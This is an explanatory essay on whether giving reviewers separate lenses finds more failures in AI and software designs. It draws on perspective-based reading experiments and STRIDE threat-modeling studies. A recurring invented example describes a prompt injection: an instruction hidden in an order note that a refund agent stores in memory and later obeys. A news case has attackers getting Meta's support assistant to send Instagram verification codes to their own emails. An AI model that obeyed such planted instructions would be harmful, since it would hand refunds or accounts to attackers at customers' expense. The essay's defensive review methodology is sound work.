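# Does assigning reviewers separate lenses find more failures in AI system designs?

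## What an assigned lens is and how to tell whether it helps

In an adversarial review, reviewers look for ways a system can fail. The reviewers may be people or language models, and they may examine either a design that hasn't been built yet or a running system. AI developers mostly know this kind of review as red teaming or threat modeling.

According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*, red teaming began in military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending force. For AI, the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developers. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, CSET objects that people use the term for all kinds of AI testing, when red teaming is a single phase of a broader process.

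Threat modeling starts from a description of the system, such as a diagram of its parts. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the process to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. A course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison breaks the first question down into users, components, data and trust boundaries. Trust boundaries are the places where information passes between parts that should not rely on each other's information without checking it.

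The organizer of a design review with several reviewers can let them all look for anything or assign each one a lens, meaning a stated concern, viewpoint or part of the system that the reviewer must stick to. The Threat Modeling Manifesto has advice that supports both approaches. It recommends a diverse team with subject experts, but it also warns against a "tendency to overfocus", because parts of a model may depend on one another. This advice comes from practitioners and includes no measurements, but researchers have tested assigned lenses, in some cases with people and in others with language models.

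### Three ways to divide one review

An online shop might put an AI agent in charge of customer service. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, such as file search or code execution. This one reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and issues a refund or changes a delivery address. It also keeps notes on earlier conversations. Its attack surface, meaning the points where someone can act on the system or feed it input, includes the chat box, photos that customers upload, notes attached to orders, whatever the tools return, and the staff accounts that can edit the agent's instructions.

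A review by concern assigns one reviewer to security, another to privacy and a third to reliability. Each reads the whole design for one kind of harm. The security reviewer looks for ways a stranger could get a refund. The privacy reviewer checks whether one customer could learn another's address, and the reliability reviewer checks what happens if the payment service times out and the agent tries again.

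In a review by component, each reviewer takes one part of the system, such as the model, a tool, the memory or a network connection, and looks for any kind of harm there. A reviewer assigned only the refund tool may notice that it accepts any amount, while one assigned only the memory may notice that it stores card numbers customers typed by mistake.

Dividing by viewpoint means that one reviewer examines the system as an attacker, another as an ordinary user, and a third as the operator who runs the service. The third reviewer is the most likely to discover, for example, that nobody can switch off refunds without switching off the whole agent.

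These divisions sort the same flaw differently. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an order note, the agent copies the note into its memory, and a week later it reads the note back and issues a refund. If lenses are divided by concern, this flaw falls under security. If they are divided by component, the memory reviewer sees harmless text and the tools reviewer sees a valid refund request. The flaw is then a boundary failure, which shows only when someone considers matters from two or more lenses together. A flaw can also fall outside every lens. For example, if the agent serves people badly when they write poor English, neither security, privacy nor reliability clearly covers the problem.

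In 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to their own email addresses. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Meta said the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not check the address against the one on file. If so, a reviewer confined to the assistant would have had nothing to find. A reviewer confined to the password-reset code might have spotted the missing check, or might have assumed that the assistant had already established who was asking.

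In assigned review, each reviewer works through a different lens. In open-ended review, every reviewer may look for any failure by any method. In repeated review, several reviewers, or several runs of one model, follow the same instructions, and their findings are pooled. A review can be both open-ended and repeated, as when three people are all told to "find whatever is wrong with this." If they are all given the same long checklist instead, the review is still repeated but hardly open-ended.

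### Scoring a group of reviewers

A finding is one problem that a reviewer reports, whether or not it is real. Recall is the share of the real failures that a reviewer found, and union recall is the share that at least one member of the group found. Measuring either requires knowing what the real failures are, so many experimenters plant flaws or use old systems whose faults are now known.

Precision is the share of findings that are real failures. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer flags as faulty. A group can raise its union recall by reporting more, so union recall means little without precision or the false positive rate beside it. *PROBE* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows this trade-off. Pooling everything that repeated runs report gives higher recall, while keeping only the findings the runs agree on gives higher precision.

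The answer key can be wrong too. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) read every flag that an auditing model had raised against supposedly clean reports and datasets, and found that the model was flagging real defects in how the clean items had been made. Mechanical scoring would have counted those flags as the model's mistakes.

The usual measure of overlap between two reviewers' findings is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one model's review matched 56 planted errors, another's matched 64, and 35 were common to both. Together they matched 56 + 64 − 35 = 85 distinct errors, so the similarity is 35/85, or 41.2%. Low overlap alone doesn't show that a lens helps, because two reviewers who are bad at finding flaws will also seldom find the same ones by chance.

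A comparison has matched effort when both arrangements get the same hours, model calls or money. Hours are a reasonable starting measure for people, but effort is harder to match for language models. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates six quantities: reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces while thinking), total tokens, cost, elapsed time, number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Two arrangements can match on one of these and differ widely on another. Song matched the number of review calls but says this did not match the computing they used.

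### Why the comparison needs one more open-ended reviewer

This example and its numbers are invented. The shop's agent has 100 real flaws. Three open-ended reviewers examine it, and each has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw. If they miss flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so together they find 65.7% of the flaws.

The chance that the third reviewer finds a flaw and both others miss it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. This reviewer is therefore the only one to find about 15 of the 100 flaws, even though all three have the same instructions and the same ability.

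Suppose the third reviewer had been assigned a privacy lens and reported 15 flaws that nobody else did. Those flaws alone wouldn't show that the lens helped, because an extra reviewer produces unique findings even without one. Song notes that any two reviewers who are imperfect and not identical raise union recall "mechanically". Testing the lens requires replacing that reviewer with another open-ended reviewer for the same number of hours and counting the unique flaws again. This is the repeated-review baseline, which a comparison of one reviewer with three specialists doesn't provide.

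Extra reviewers also bring extra false alarms. Suppose the same design has 1,000 sound features and each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of them, again independently. One reviewer reports 30 real flaws and 50 false ones, a precision of 37.5%. The three together report about 66 real flaws and 143 false ones, so precision drops to 32%. A test of a lens should therefore compare false alarms against the baseline too, since the baseline already includes the extra ones that come from adding reviewers.

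Work on multi-agent systems, where several language models exchange messages before they answer, shows most clearly how much a proper baseline matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 paired comparisons in which the multi-agent system beat a single pass by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage vanished or reversed when the baseline drew several samples from the single model. In figures that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, a single run averages 67.0% accuracy, a debate among agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five runs without debate 74.7%. Measuring accuracy on benchmarks differs from reviewing a design, but comparing only against a single run is the same mistake in both.

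*PACE* also has a rule for cases where a resource can't be matched exactly. An experimenter may credit a gain only against a baseline that used at least as much of that resource. A baseline that used no more and did as well or better rules the gain out. Any other result is undetermined. For example, if three lens reviewers with ten hours each do better than three open-ended reviewers with six hours each, the comparison doesn't show whether the lenses helped. If the open-ended reviewers do better despite having less time, that result rules out a gain from the lenses.

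A repeated baseline can still lose to another method with the same budget. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that several small teams of cooperating agents beat separate agents given the same budget, and that the lead grew with the budget. The paper isn't about reviewing, and its approach relies on some way to pick the best result.

### When open-ended reviewers miss the same things

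The 65.7% holds only if reviewers miss failures independently. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) gives the general formula for user interfaces. If an interface has N problems and one evaluator or test user finds the average problem with probability λ, then i of them together find N(1 − (1 − λ)^i). Across eleven interfaces, the fitted λ averaged 0.31, close to the invented 30%, though it ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The curve fitted well, but single evaluators found slightly more problems than the fitted λ implied. A small positive correlation between different people's findings would explain the gap.

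The correlation can be large. Suppose the three reviewers in the invented case each had a 55% chance of finding any flaw in the same easy half and a 5% chance of finding any flaw in the hard half. Each would still find 30% on average. Together they would find 1 − 0.45³ = 90.9% of the easy half and 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of the hard half, or 52.6% overall. That is about 13 points lower than in the original case, and nobody could detect the drop from a single reviewer's score.

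Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two applications of the same method both miss a flaw more often than independence predicts, unless every flaw is equally hard for the method to find. If θ is the probability that the method misses a particular flaw, both applications miss a randomly chosen flaw with a probability equal to the mean of θ². This equals the square of the mean of θ, which is the probability under independence, plus the variance of θ, which is positive unless θ is the same for every flaw. In the example, the mean of θ is 0.70 and the variance is 0.0625, so two reviewers using the same method both miss 55% of the flaws, while independence predicts 49%.

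Repeated runs of one language model can catch far fewer defects than independent readings would. In Dong's tests, one reading by an auditing model caught 10.7% of the defective programs. If the readings were independent and the defects equally hard to catch, eight readings would have caught about 60%. The eight actual readings caught 30.0%, and they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

Assigning different lenses could make reviewers less likely to miss the same flaws. The chance that two different methods both miss a flaw is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across flaws. This covariance is negative when the flaws that are hard for one method are easy for the other, which is roughly what people hope for when they assign lenses. Littlewood and colleagues show that using each method once is then guaranteed to find more than using either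 one twice, provided the two methods are equally effective when doubled. Without that condition, there is no guarantee. Using miss rates from students who verified railway-signaling programs, they estimate that two rounds of code checking leave 24.4% of the faults, two rounds of testing leave 30.6%, and one of each leaves 18.9%. But if half the faults in a new program are of the kind that checkers find hard, a coarser estimate is that two rounds of testing leave 19.2% and one of each leaves 19.4%, even though the covariance is still negative.

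### Three lenses against three open-ended reviewers

In the invented shop example, suppose three lens reviewers replace the open-ended ones and spend the same time. Each has a 60% chance of finding a flaw inside their own lens and a 10% chance of finding one outside it. All three miss a flaw that belongs to one lens with probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324, so the group finds 67.6% of such flaws. They all miss a flaw that belongs to no lens, including boundary failures, with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the group finds 27.1% of those.

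The table puts the invented groups side by side. The third row assumes that the three lenses hold equal numbers of flaws.

| Invented group of three | One reviewer finds | All three find | Only the third finds | Overlap of any two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, independent misses | 30% | 65.7% | 14.7% | 18% |
| Open-ended, same easy half | 30% | 52.6% | 7.8% | 34% |
| Lenses, flaws inside one lens | 26.7% | 67.6% | 18.6% | 9% |
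| Lenses, flaws inside no lens | 10% | 27.1% | 8.1% | 5% |

On flaws that fall under one of the lenses, the average lens reviewer catches fewer than an open-ended reviewer, but the lens group catches more than the open-ended group. If each lens reviewer caught 26.7% of these flaws and their misses were independent, the group would have caught only 60.6%. The rest of its recall comes from the negative covariance between their misses. The bottom row of the table has the lowest overlap and by far the worst recall.

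Which group finds more flaws overall depends on s, the share of flaws that lie outside every lens. The lens group finds 0.676(1 − s) + 0.271s of all flaws, or 0.676 − 0.405s. If open-ended reviewers find the flaws outside every lens at their average rate, their total doesn't depend on s. The lens group then breaks even with the independent group when 0.676 − 0.405s = 0.657, which gives s = 0.019/0.405, or about 5%. It breaks even with the group with the shared easy half when s = 0.150/0.405, or about 37%.

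In many real reviews, 5% and 37% would justify opposite decisions, even though the lens reviewers are the same in both cases. The figures differ only because the open-ended reviewers' misses are more alike in one case than in the other. An experimenter who tests only the lens group can't observe how alike those misses are, however carefully they score the findings.

The other inputs matter nearly as much. If a lens raises a reviewer's chance of finding a flaw inside it to 50% instead of 60%, the group with lenses finds 59.5% of the flaws that belong to a lens. It then finds fewer flaws than the independent group at every value of s, and its break-even against the other group falls to 21%. So an experiment has to measure how much better people get at finding flaws inside their lens and how much worse they get outside it.

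The assumption about failures outside the lenses could be wrong in either direction. These failures may be hard for everybody to find. If open-ended reviewers with the shared easy half each have only a 5% chance of finding them, the group finds 14.3%, which is fewer than the lens group finds, and the lenses stay ahead whatever share of failures falls outside them. If a reviewer who is free to follow a refund from chat box to bank account finds such failures easily, at 55%, the break-even share drops from 37% to 19%. Settling this requires measuring each group's recall separately for failures inside and outside the lenses.

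The share s is probably the hardest number to get, because nobody has the full list of flaws in a real system. In an experiment with planted flaws, the experimenter determines s by choosing the flaws and the lenses. For example, s is zero if the experimenter plants equal numbers of security, privacy and reliability flaws and assigns a reviewer to each category.

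## Perspective-based reading: experiments with people inspecting software documents

In the 1990s, software engineers began testing the effect of assigning reviewers separate lenses, in experiments with people inspecting software. In an inspection, several people read a requirements document, design or code for defects before anybody builds on it. They usually read alone at first, then meet to merge their lists and throw out false alarms. The author then corrects the remaining defects.

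In ad hoc reading, a form of open-ended review, inspectors get no guidance. In checklist reading, they all answer the same list of questions, such as whether every variable has a value before the program uses it. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, see several problems with checklists. People build them from past defects, so readers may overlook new kinds. Checklists rarely explain how to answer their questions, and readers don't have to write down how they reached an answer. Every reader also has to go through every detail.

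Perspective-based reading gives each inspector a viewpoint and something to make. Basili, Green and colleagues described it in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (1996). One inspector reads a requirements document as the tester of the future system, one as its designer and one as its user. The designer has to sketch a high-level design from the document, and the user has to draft a manual. The tester has to write a test or a set of tests for every requirement, while answering five questions:

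- Is there enough information to identify the item under test and decide what counts as passing?
- Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
- Will the test give the right value in the right units?
- Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that change the test?
- Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the tester knows about the application?

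Readers find defects when they get stuck. If a specification requires a bank machine to refuse "large" withdrawals, most people can read the sentence without noticing a problem. A tester who has to write down an amount that the machine should refuse will get stuck, because the specification doesn't define "large".

This procedure narrows what the inspector looks for and also makes the inspector work with the document instead of scanning it. An organizer could require that work without narrowing the search, for example by having all three inspectors write tests. So if perspective readers do better than other readers, the lens isn't necessarily the reason.

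### Lenses based on kinds of defect

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili had tried dividing the review by type of defect rather than by viewpoint, as perspective-based reading does. In their defect-based reading, each reader looks for one class of defects: inconsistent data types, violations of safety properties, or ambiguous and missing information.

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarizes that experiment and its replications. Porter and his colleagues ran it twice, with 24 students each time, on specifications for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. Defect-based readers found more defects than ad hoc or checklist readers did, about 35% more according to Basili and colleagues. They did better on the defects their instructions targeted and about as well as the other readers on the rest. Checklist readers did no better than ad hoc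 readers.

That would be close to an ideal result for anyone who assigns lenses, because the students apparently focused on their lens without missing more flaws outside it, unlike the invented lens reviewers in the online-shop example.

Other groups had mixed success in repeating the result. A replication with 18 professional developers at Lucent confirmed all of it. In Bari, 30 students did no better with the defect-based instructions, even on the defects the instructions targeted, and 24 students in Linköping did no better either. At Strathclyde, 50 students did better on the cruise control document but not on the water-level one. When Hayes combined the five experiments in 1999, the effects varied too much to treat as a single effect. Two suggested explanations were that American readers knew the notation better and that cruise control was more common in American cars. The Strathclyde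 result counts against the second, because the instructions helped those European students only on the cruise control document.

### The experiment at NASA

Basili and colleagues recruited volunteers from the professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 for a pilot in November 1994 and 14 others for a second run in June 1995. On the first day, each developer read two documents using the laboratory's usual technique, which relied on types of concern that people there had collected over the years. On the second day, the experimenters taught each developer one perspective and handed out two new documents.

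Two of the documents were generic specifications, one for a bank machine (17 pages, 29 planted defects) and one for a parking garage (16 pages, 27 planted defects). The other two came from NASA's work on flight dynamics and had 15 planted defects each. Half the developers read the first document of each pair with the usual technique and the second with a perspective, while the other half swapped the two documents. Two graders marked every review without knowing which technique the reader had used.

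Participants worked alone, because 12 people would have made only four teams of three. Basili and colleagues simulated the teams afterward. They formed every possible trio of one tester, one designer and one user, counted a defect as found if any member had found it, and averaged the results. They did the same for every possible trio of readers who had used the usual technique, so the comparison includes teams of the same size whose members all used the same technique.

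| Run and documents | One reader, usual technique | One reader, perspective | Three pooled, usual technique | Three pooled, perspectives | p-value for teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, generic | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| Pilot, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, generic | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

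The p-values come from dividing the readers between the two halves in every possible way and ranking the result of the actual division among all the results. For the generic documents in 1995, the actual division ranked second out of 3,003.

Perspective trios found more defects than trios using the usual technique in all four rows, but much of their largest gain came from individual readers finding more. In that row, readers using the usual technique individually found 24.6% of the defects. If their misses were independent, three of them would together find 57.2%. The actual trios found 48.2%, or 84% of that. Perspective readers individually found 32.1%, and if their misses had been just as alike, a trio would have found about 57.9%. The actual perspective trios found 62.4%. So roughly 10 of the 14 points came from better individual reading, and only 4 or 5 came from readers missing different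 things. The same calculation attributes between 1.5 and about 3 points to different misses in the other rows. The split is rough because the independent case treats all readers as equally able and all defects as equally hard to find.

The overlap between perspectives also depended on the document. In 1995, readers assigned a perspective found 23 of the defects in the bank machine document, and all three perspectives had five of those in common. For one of the NASA documents, they had eight of the 15 defects in common. The developers knew NASA's documents well, and several said they were tempted to go back to their usual way of reading them.

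The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone used the usual technique first. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who had just learned a perspective might keep using it. But anything the developers learned on the first day about spotting planted defects would make the perspectives look more effective. Basili and colleagues suggest adding a control group that gets no training on the second day. They had left one out because those volunteers would have gained nothing from taking part.

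Perspectives also had an advantage on the generic documents in two university replications. In Kaiserslautern, with runs of 25 and 26 people, both individuals and simulated teams did better with perspectives than with ad hoc reading. In Maryland, 66 people found more defects with perspectives but were significantly less productive, so at least some of the gain took extra time. In Trondheim, Sørumgård gave some of 48 readers more detailed instructions for their perspectives. Those readers took longer than the readers with the original instructions and didn't find significantly more defects.

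### Professionals reading code and designs

The Bosch Telecom studies controlled for the order in which developers used the two techniques. Laitenberger and colleagues trained 60 professional developers in code inspection, in three runs of 20. In each run, one group started with a checklist and the other with a perspective, then both switched techniques and read a new piece of code. The six pieces ranged from 375 to 915 lines and had 8 to 16 known defects each.

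The checklist had 27 questions and fitted on one page. The two perspectives, code analyst and tester, both involved drawing a chart of which functions call which. The code analyst then worked out what each function does, starting with functions that call no others, and compared the answer with the specification. The tester wrote test cases that would exercise every branch and loop and traced them through the code by hand. The experimenters put one code analyst and one tester in each pair and counted the defects that either found before they met. The same two people also formed the checklist pair for the other piece of code.

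Perspective pairs found more defects in all three runs. The published effect sizes and standard deviations imply leads of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, with p-values of 0.007, 0.10 and 0.02. The paper reports a mean effect of 1.08 standard deviations, which includes an adjustment for comparing each pair with itself. Without that adjustment, the three effects are 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06.

The developers could take as long as they liked, so the two groups spent different amounts of time. Perspective readers averaged 146 minutes in the first run, against 115 for checklist readers, and 133 against 119 in the second. In the third run they spent less time than checklist readers, 151 minutes against 168, and still had their biggest lead of the three runs in defects found. Only the third run meets the rule in *PACE* for crediting a gain, and it is good evidence that a perspective procedure can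 beat a checklist among professionals. When meeting time is included, perspective pairs also spent less time per defect in all three runs.

The two perspectives together seem to have missed few defects. Perspective readers collectively found every known defect in three pieces of code and all but one in each of the other three. The known defects were those planted for the experiment and any others that a reader reported, so the list would omit any real flaw that was neither planted nor noticed.

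Perspective-based reading also did well in an experiment with 18 practitioners reading designs in UML, a standard notation for drawing software as diagrams. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) used designs for a web quiz, with 21 defects, and a shop's sales system, with 19. Each perspective team had a designer, a tester and an implementer, who checked whether a programmer could build the system from the diagrams. These teams found 58% of the defects on average, 41% more than checklist teams found, and spent 58% less time per defect. If it's fair to multiply those two averages, perspective teams also spent about 40% less time in total, so extra time can't explain why they found more defects.

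The participants had a median of two years' programming experience, and none had taken part in an inspection before. The experimenters added some of the defects and also wrote the perspective instructions and the checklist. Before the experiment, they revised both after trying them on the documents. People who know where the defects are could easily write instructions that unintentionally lead readers to them.

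### Less overlap can mean fewer defects found

Advocates usually said that perspectives work by reducing overlap, since readers who concentrate on different defects don't duplicate each other's work. The Bosch paper contains a mathematical argument against this explanation. Let P be the chance that a checklist reader finds a given defect. A perspective reader has a higher chance H of finding a defect that the perspective targets and a lower chance L of finding any other. Suppose also that every defect belongs to exactly one of two perspectives and that readers miss defects independently.

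Two checklist readers together find 2P − P² of the defects, and both of them find P². One reader from each perspective together find H + L − HL, and both of them find HL. If P is 0.5, the checklist pair finds 75% of the defects and 25% are found twice. The paper simulates perspective pairs with different values of H and L:

| Chance of finding a targeted defect | Chance of finding any other defect | The pair finds | Both readers find |
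|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 89% | 37% |
| 80% | 12% | 82% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 64% | 6% |

The perspective pair in the top row finds more defects than the checklist pair, even though its readers duplicate more work. The perspective pair in the bottom row duplicates almost no work but finds fewer defects than the checklist pair. If perspective readers have only a 10% chance of finding defects they don't target, they need a chance above 72% of finding the ones they do target to match the checklist pair. An organizer who judges lenses by how little the reviewers' findings overlap could therefore pick the worst of the three arrangements.

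Every defect in the model belongs to a perspective, so there are no boundary failures. Adding defects that neither perspective targets would make the condition harder to meet.

### Do the perspectives find different defects?

Regnell and colleagues directly tested the assumption behind perspective-based reading. Thirty master's students at Lund University, ten per perspective, read the bank machine or the parking garage specification. The researchers spread experience evenly across the perspectives and had no ad hoc or checklist group. The students found 25.2% of the defects on average, about the same share as the perspective readers found in the generic documents in NASA's pilot.

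Readers from the three perspectives didn't differ significantly in the share of defects they found, the number they found per hour, or which defects they found. Defects that many readers from one perspective found also tended to be found by many readers from the others, although people assign separate lenses in the hope that reviewers will find different defects. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 for the parking garage document and from 0.26 to 0.50 for the bank machine document.

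A result like this could mean that there were too few readers. Regnell and colleagues simulated inspections in which each perspective was better at finding one third of the defects. Their test reliably detected the difference when the chance of finding a defect was more than about 20 to 30 percentage points higher inside the perspective than outside it. They call such differences relatively small, but a 30-point gap seems large when readers find 25% of defects on average, since it means finding 45% of the targeted defects and 15% of the rest.

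But even a gap that large would help a team only a little. If readers miss defects independently, three such readers, one from each perspective, would find 1 − 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 60.3% of the defects, while three unfocused readers who each find 25% of all the defects would find 57.8%. So the experiment could have missed a real difference between the perspectives, but that difference probably wouldn't have mattered much unless focusing also made the readers better on average.

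The paper also lists which student found which defect, so teams with one reader from each perspective can be compared with teams of three readers from the same perspective. Both kinds of team have the same number of readers, and every reader has to produce something, so the teams differ only in their mix of viewpoints. This separates the effect of the lens from the effect of writing tests or drafting a manual.

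For the parking garage document, mixed teams and single-perspective teams both find an average of 14.3 of the 30 defects. For the bank machine document, mixed teams average 15.4 of the 29 defects and single-perspective teams average 15.0. The bank machine averages leave out one student, because one appendix lists 13 defects for this student and another lists zero. The paper's own test of which defects the perspectives found in that document used the zero.

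No more than five readers used each perspective on each document, so these averages could easily be off by a defect or more. Still, they are a direct comparison of assigned and repeated review, and they show almost no advantage for the mixture of lenses. The Lund result was the prior expectation for a later experiment in which a language model applied nineteen lenses.

An experiment at Osaka University gave stronger evidence against perspectives. Checklist teams beat perspective teams, although individual readers performed about equally well with either method (70% with checklists and 69% with perspectives). The checklist teams can therefore only have done better because their members' misses overlapped less, even though they all used the same checklist.

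### Repeating an inspection with the same instructions

In N-fold inspection, N separate teams inspect the same document with the same instructions, and the organizer pools their findings. This makes sense only if teams with identical instructions still find different defects.

In the Lund data, a single reader of the parking garage document found 23% of the defects on average, three readers from the same perspective found 48%, and all 15 readers together found 80%. If their misses had been independent and the defects equally hard to find, the 15 readers would have found about 98%. None of them found six of the 30 defects, and a new lens would have been most useful for those six. The 15 readers already covered the tester, designer and user perspectives, so another round of the same three would probably not have helped much.

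The benefit of adding people can level off even sooner. Laitenberger and colleagues recount that Porter and others compared code inspections with one, two and four inspectors. Two found significantly more defects than one, but four did little better than two. Since a third or fourth inspector adds little without a lens, assigning lenses may make most sense for those inspectors.

### Why the results disagree

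The apparent benefit of perspectives may depend on what experimenters compare them with. In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (2009), Ciolkowski combined the available experiments and found no clear overall benefit for teams. On requirements documents, perspective teams did better than ad hoc teams but worse than checklist teams. This fits the NASA experiment and its replications, which compared perspectives with ad hoc reading or the laboratory's usual technique. If the benefit comes mainly from giving readers some guidance, a good checklist might provide it too.

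The quality of the checklist must also matter, since Porter, Votta and Basili found that inspecting with a checklist was no better than inspecting without one. At Bosch, the experimenters assembled a generic checklist from existing lists and books on the C language. For the UML experiment, they found no suitable checklist and wrote their own. Neither experiment shows how perspectives would compare with a checklist a company had refined over many projects.

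Another possibility is that perspectives suit code and designs better than requirements. Ciolkowski's unfavorable comparison with checklists concerns requirements documents, while the favorable comparisons at Bosch and with UML concern code and designs. A tester reading code can trace a test case line by line and compare the result with a specification, which is a more definite task than imagining tests for a system that doesn't exist yet. But the kind of document isn't the only thing the Bosch and UML experiments have in common, because Laitenberger was an author of both.

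He also co-wrote the NASA paper and the Kaiserslautern replication. Groups in Lund and Osaka that did not include him found either no difference between perspectives or a disadvantage for perspective teams. Ciolkowski reports "strong indicators of researcher bias" in this literature. His verdict carries some weight because he worked on the Kaiserslautern replication. One exception to the pattern is Lanubile, who helped run the NASA experiment and then the one in Bari that found no advantage for defect-based reading.

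The combined result isn't settled. Madeyski and Kitchenham (2015) corrected and re-analyzed Ciolkowski's data set, which has 21 entries, in a paper on how an experiment's design affects the effect sizes that a meta-analysis combines. Such corrections matter because an effect size can depend on how it is calculated. In the first Bosch run, the same lead in defects found is 0.79 standard deviations by one method and 1.46 by another, so anyone averaging it with results from a differently designed experiment has to choose between them.

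Experience did not consistently predict how well readers did with perspectives. In the NASA experiment, readers' years in a role had little to do with how well they did when reading from that perspective. In the Maryland replication with 66 people, readers with low or medium experience improved with perspectives, while highly experienced readers did not improve significantly. The Bosch developers did benefit, though most rated themselves as experienced in C.

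Compliance may account for some of these differences. One NASA developer welcomed having a single perspective because "I get confused trying to wear all the hats!" Developers with more experience were more likely to abandon the procedure, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." At Bosch, the experimenters collected the readers' charts and test cases and concluded that people had followed the instructions, even though only 11 of the 60 developers considered perspectives the easiest technique to use, while 34 chose the checklist. An expert who stops using an assigned lens is doing open-ended review, so an experiment that doesn't check compliance may compare two groups who read in much the same way.

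Simulated teams probably don't explain the disagreement. Pooling individual lists would be misleading if inspectors found many more defects by talking to each other, but meetings produced no net improvement in the original defect-based experiment or in the Bari and Strathclyde replications. Teams dropped about as many defects that somebody had found alone as they discovered together. Laitenberger and colleagues also saw very few gains or losses in real meetings at Bosch.

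Meetings also remove false alarms, but we can learn little about them from these experiments. Basili and colleagues scored readers by the share of planted defects they found, Regnell and colleagues removed false positives before counting, and the Bosch results cover only real defects. A perspective could double the number of false alarms without changing these scores. The only hint comes from Trondheim, where readers with more detailed instructions reported significantly fewer potential defects, with no significant change in the number of real defects they found.

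## STRIDE and other security threat modeling methods under test

Software inspectors mostly look for mistakes that a document's author made. Threat modelers look for things an attacker could do to a system, often while it is still a sketch, so experiments with them come closer to an adversarial review of a design. Most of these experiments use STRIDE, a method that Microsoft developed and uses on its own products. The name stands for six categories of threat, which the invented online shop and its refund agent can illustrate:

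- Spoofing means posing as another person or program, as when a stranger writes to the agent as the customer.
- Tampering means changing data or software without permission, such as the delivery address in an order record.
- Repudiation means being able to deny an action. A customer might collect a refund and then deny having asked for it, and the shop has no log to settle the matter.
- Information disclosure means getting hold of private information. The agent might tell one customer where another lives.
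- Denial of service means making the system unavailable, for example by flooding the agent with messages.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers meant for someone else, such as getting the agent to issue a refund that only a manager may approve.

### Working through a small diagram

Analysts using STRIDE first draw a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. The diagram contains external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Analysts can also mark trust boundaries on it.

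A minimal diagram of the shop has eight elements. The customer and the payment service are external entities, the agent is a process, and the order records are a data store. The four data flows are the customer's message to the agent, the note a customer attaches to an order, the order record the agent reads, and the refund request it sends to the payment service.

The categories an analyst considers depend on the type of element. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) uses a table that pairs external entities with spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are paired with tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes with all six categories. The shop's diagram therefore gives (2 × 2) + (4 × 3) + 3 + 6 = 25 pairs of element and category. For each pair, the analyst looks through a tree of typical threats,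 discards those that can't apply to the system, and writes up the rest.

In the refund attack from the shop example, the agent obeys an instruction hidden in an order note. This fits under elevation of privilege at the agent, but the analyst will find it there only by remembering that customers write some of the text the agent reads.

STRIDE splits a review by both concern and component, but it doesn't split the work among reviewers. In the experiments described here, each STRIDE team applied all six categories. These experiments can show how much of a design people cover when they follow a fixed set of lenses, but not what would happen if six reviewers took one category each.

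### What student teams missed

Scandariato and his colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analyzed a newspaper publisher's online system that had no security mechanisms yet. Each team could analyze all or part of the system. The diagrams had 14 elements on average, to which an average of 214 threats applied. Because that was too many to write up, the teams described each kind of threat once instead of repeating it for every similar element. That left about 60 threats for each team to find.

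The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 81% and recall was 36%. Students found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent documenting them.

Two of the ten teams raised the average recall. One found 53 of its 55 threats (96%) and another found 38 of 60 (63%), while the other eight found between 13% and 37%. Teams that spent more hours didn't find more, though ten teams are too few to show much about whether extra time helps.

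For denial of service, teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. In the two categories with the most misses, Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that students kept forgetting, and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. If so, different teams probably missed different threats. Pooling the findings of several teams with the same instructions would then have raised recall considerably, but the paper doesn't do this.

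In the third year, 16 students in four teams analyzed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams were over three times as large, averaging 47 elements. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 31%.

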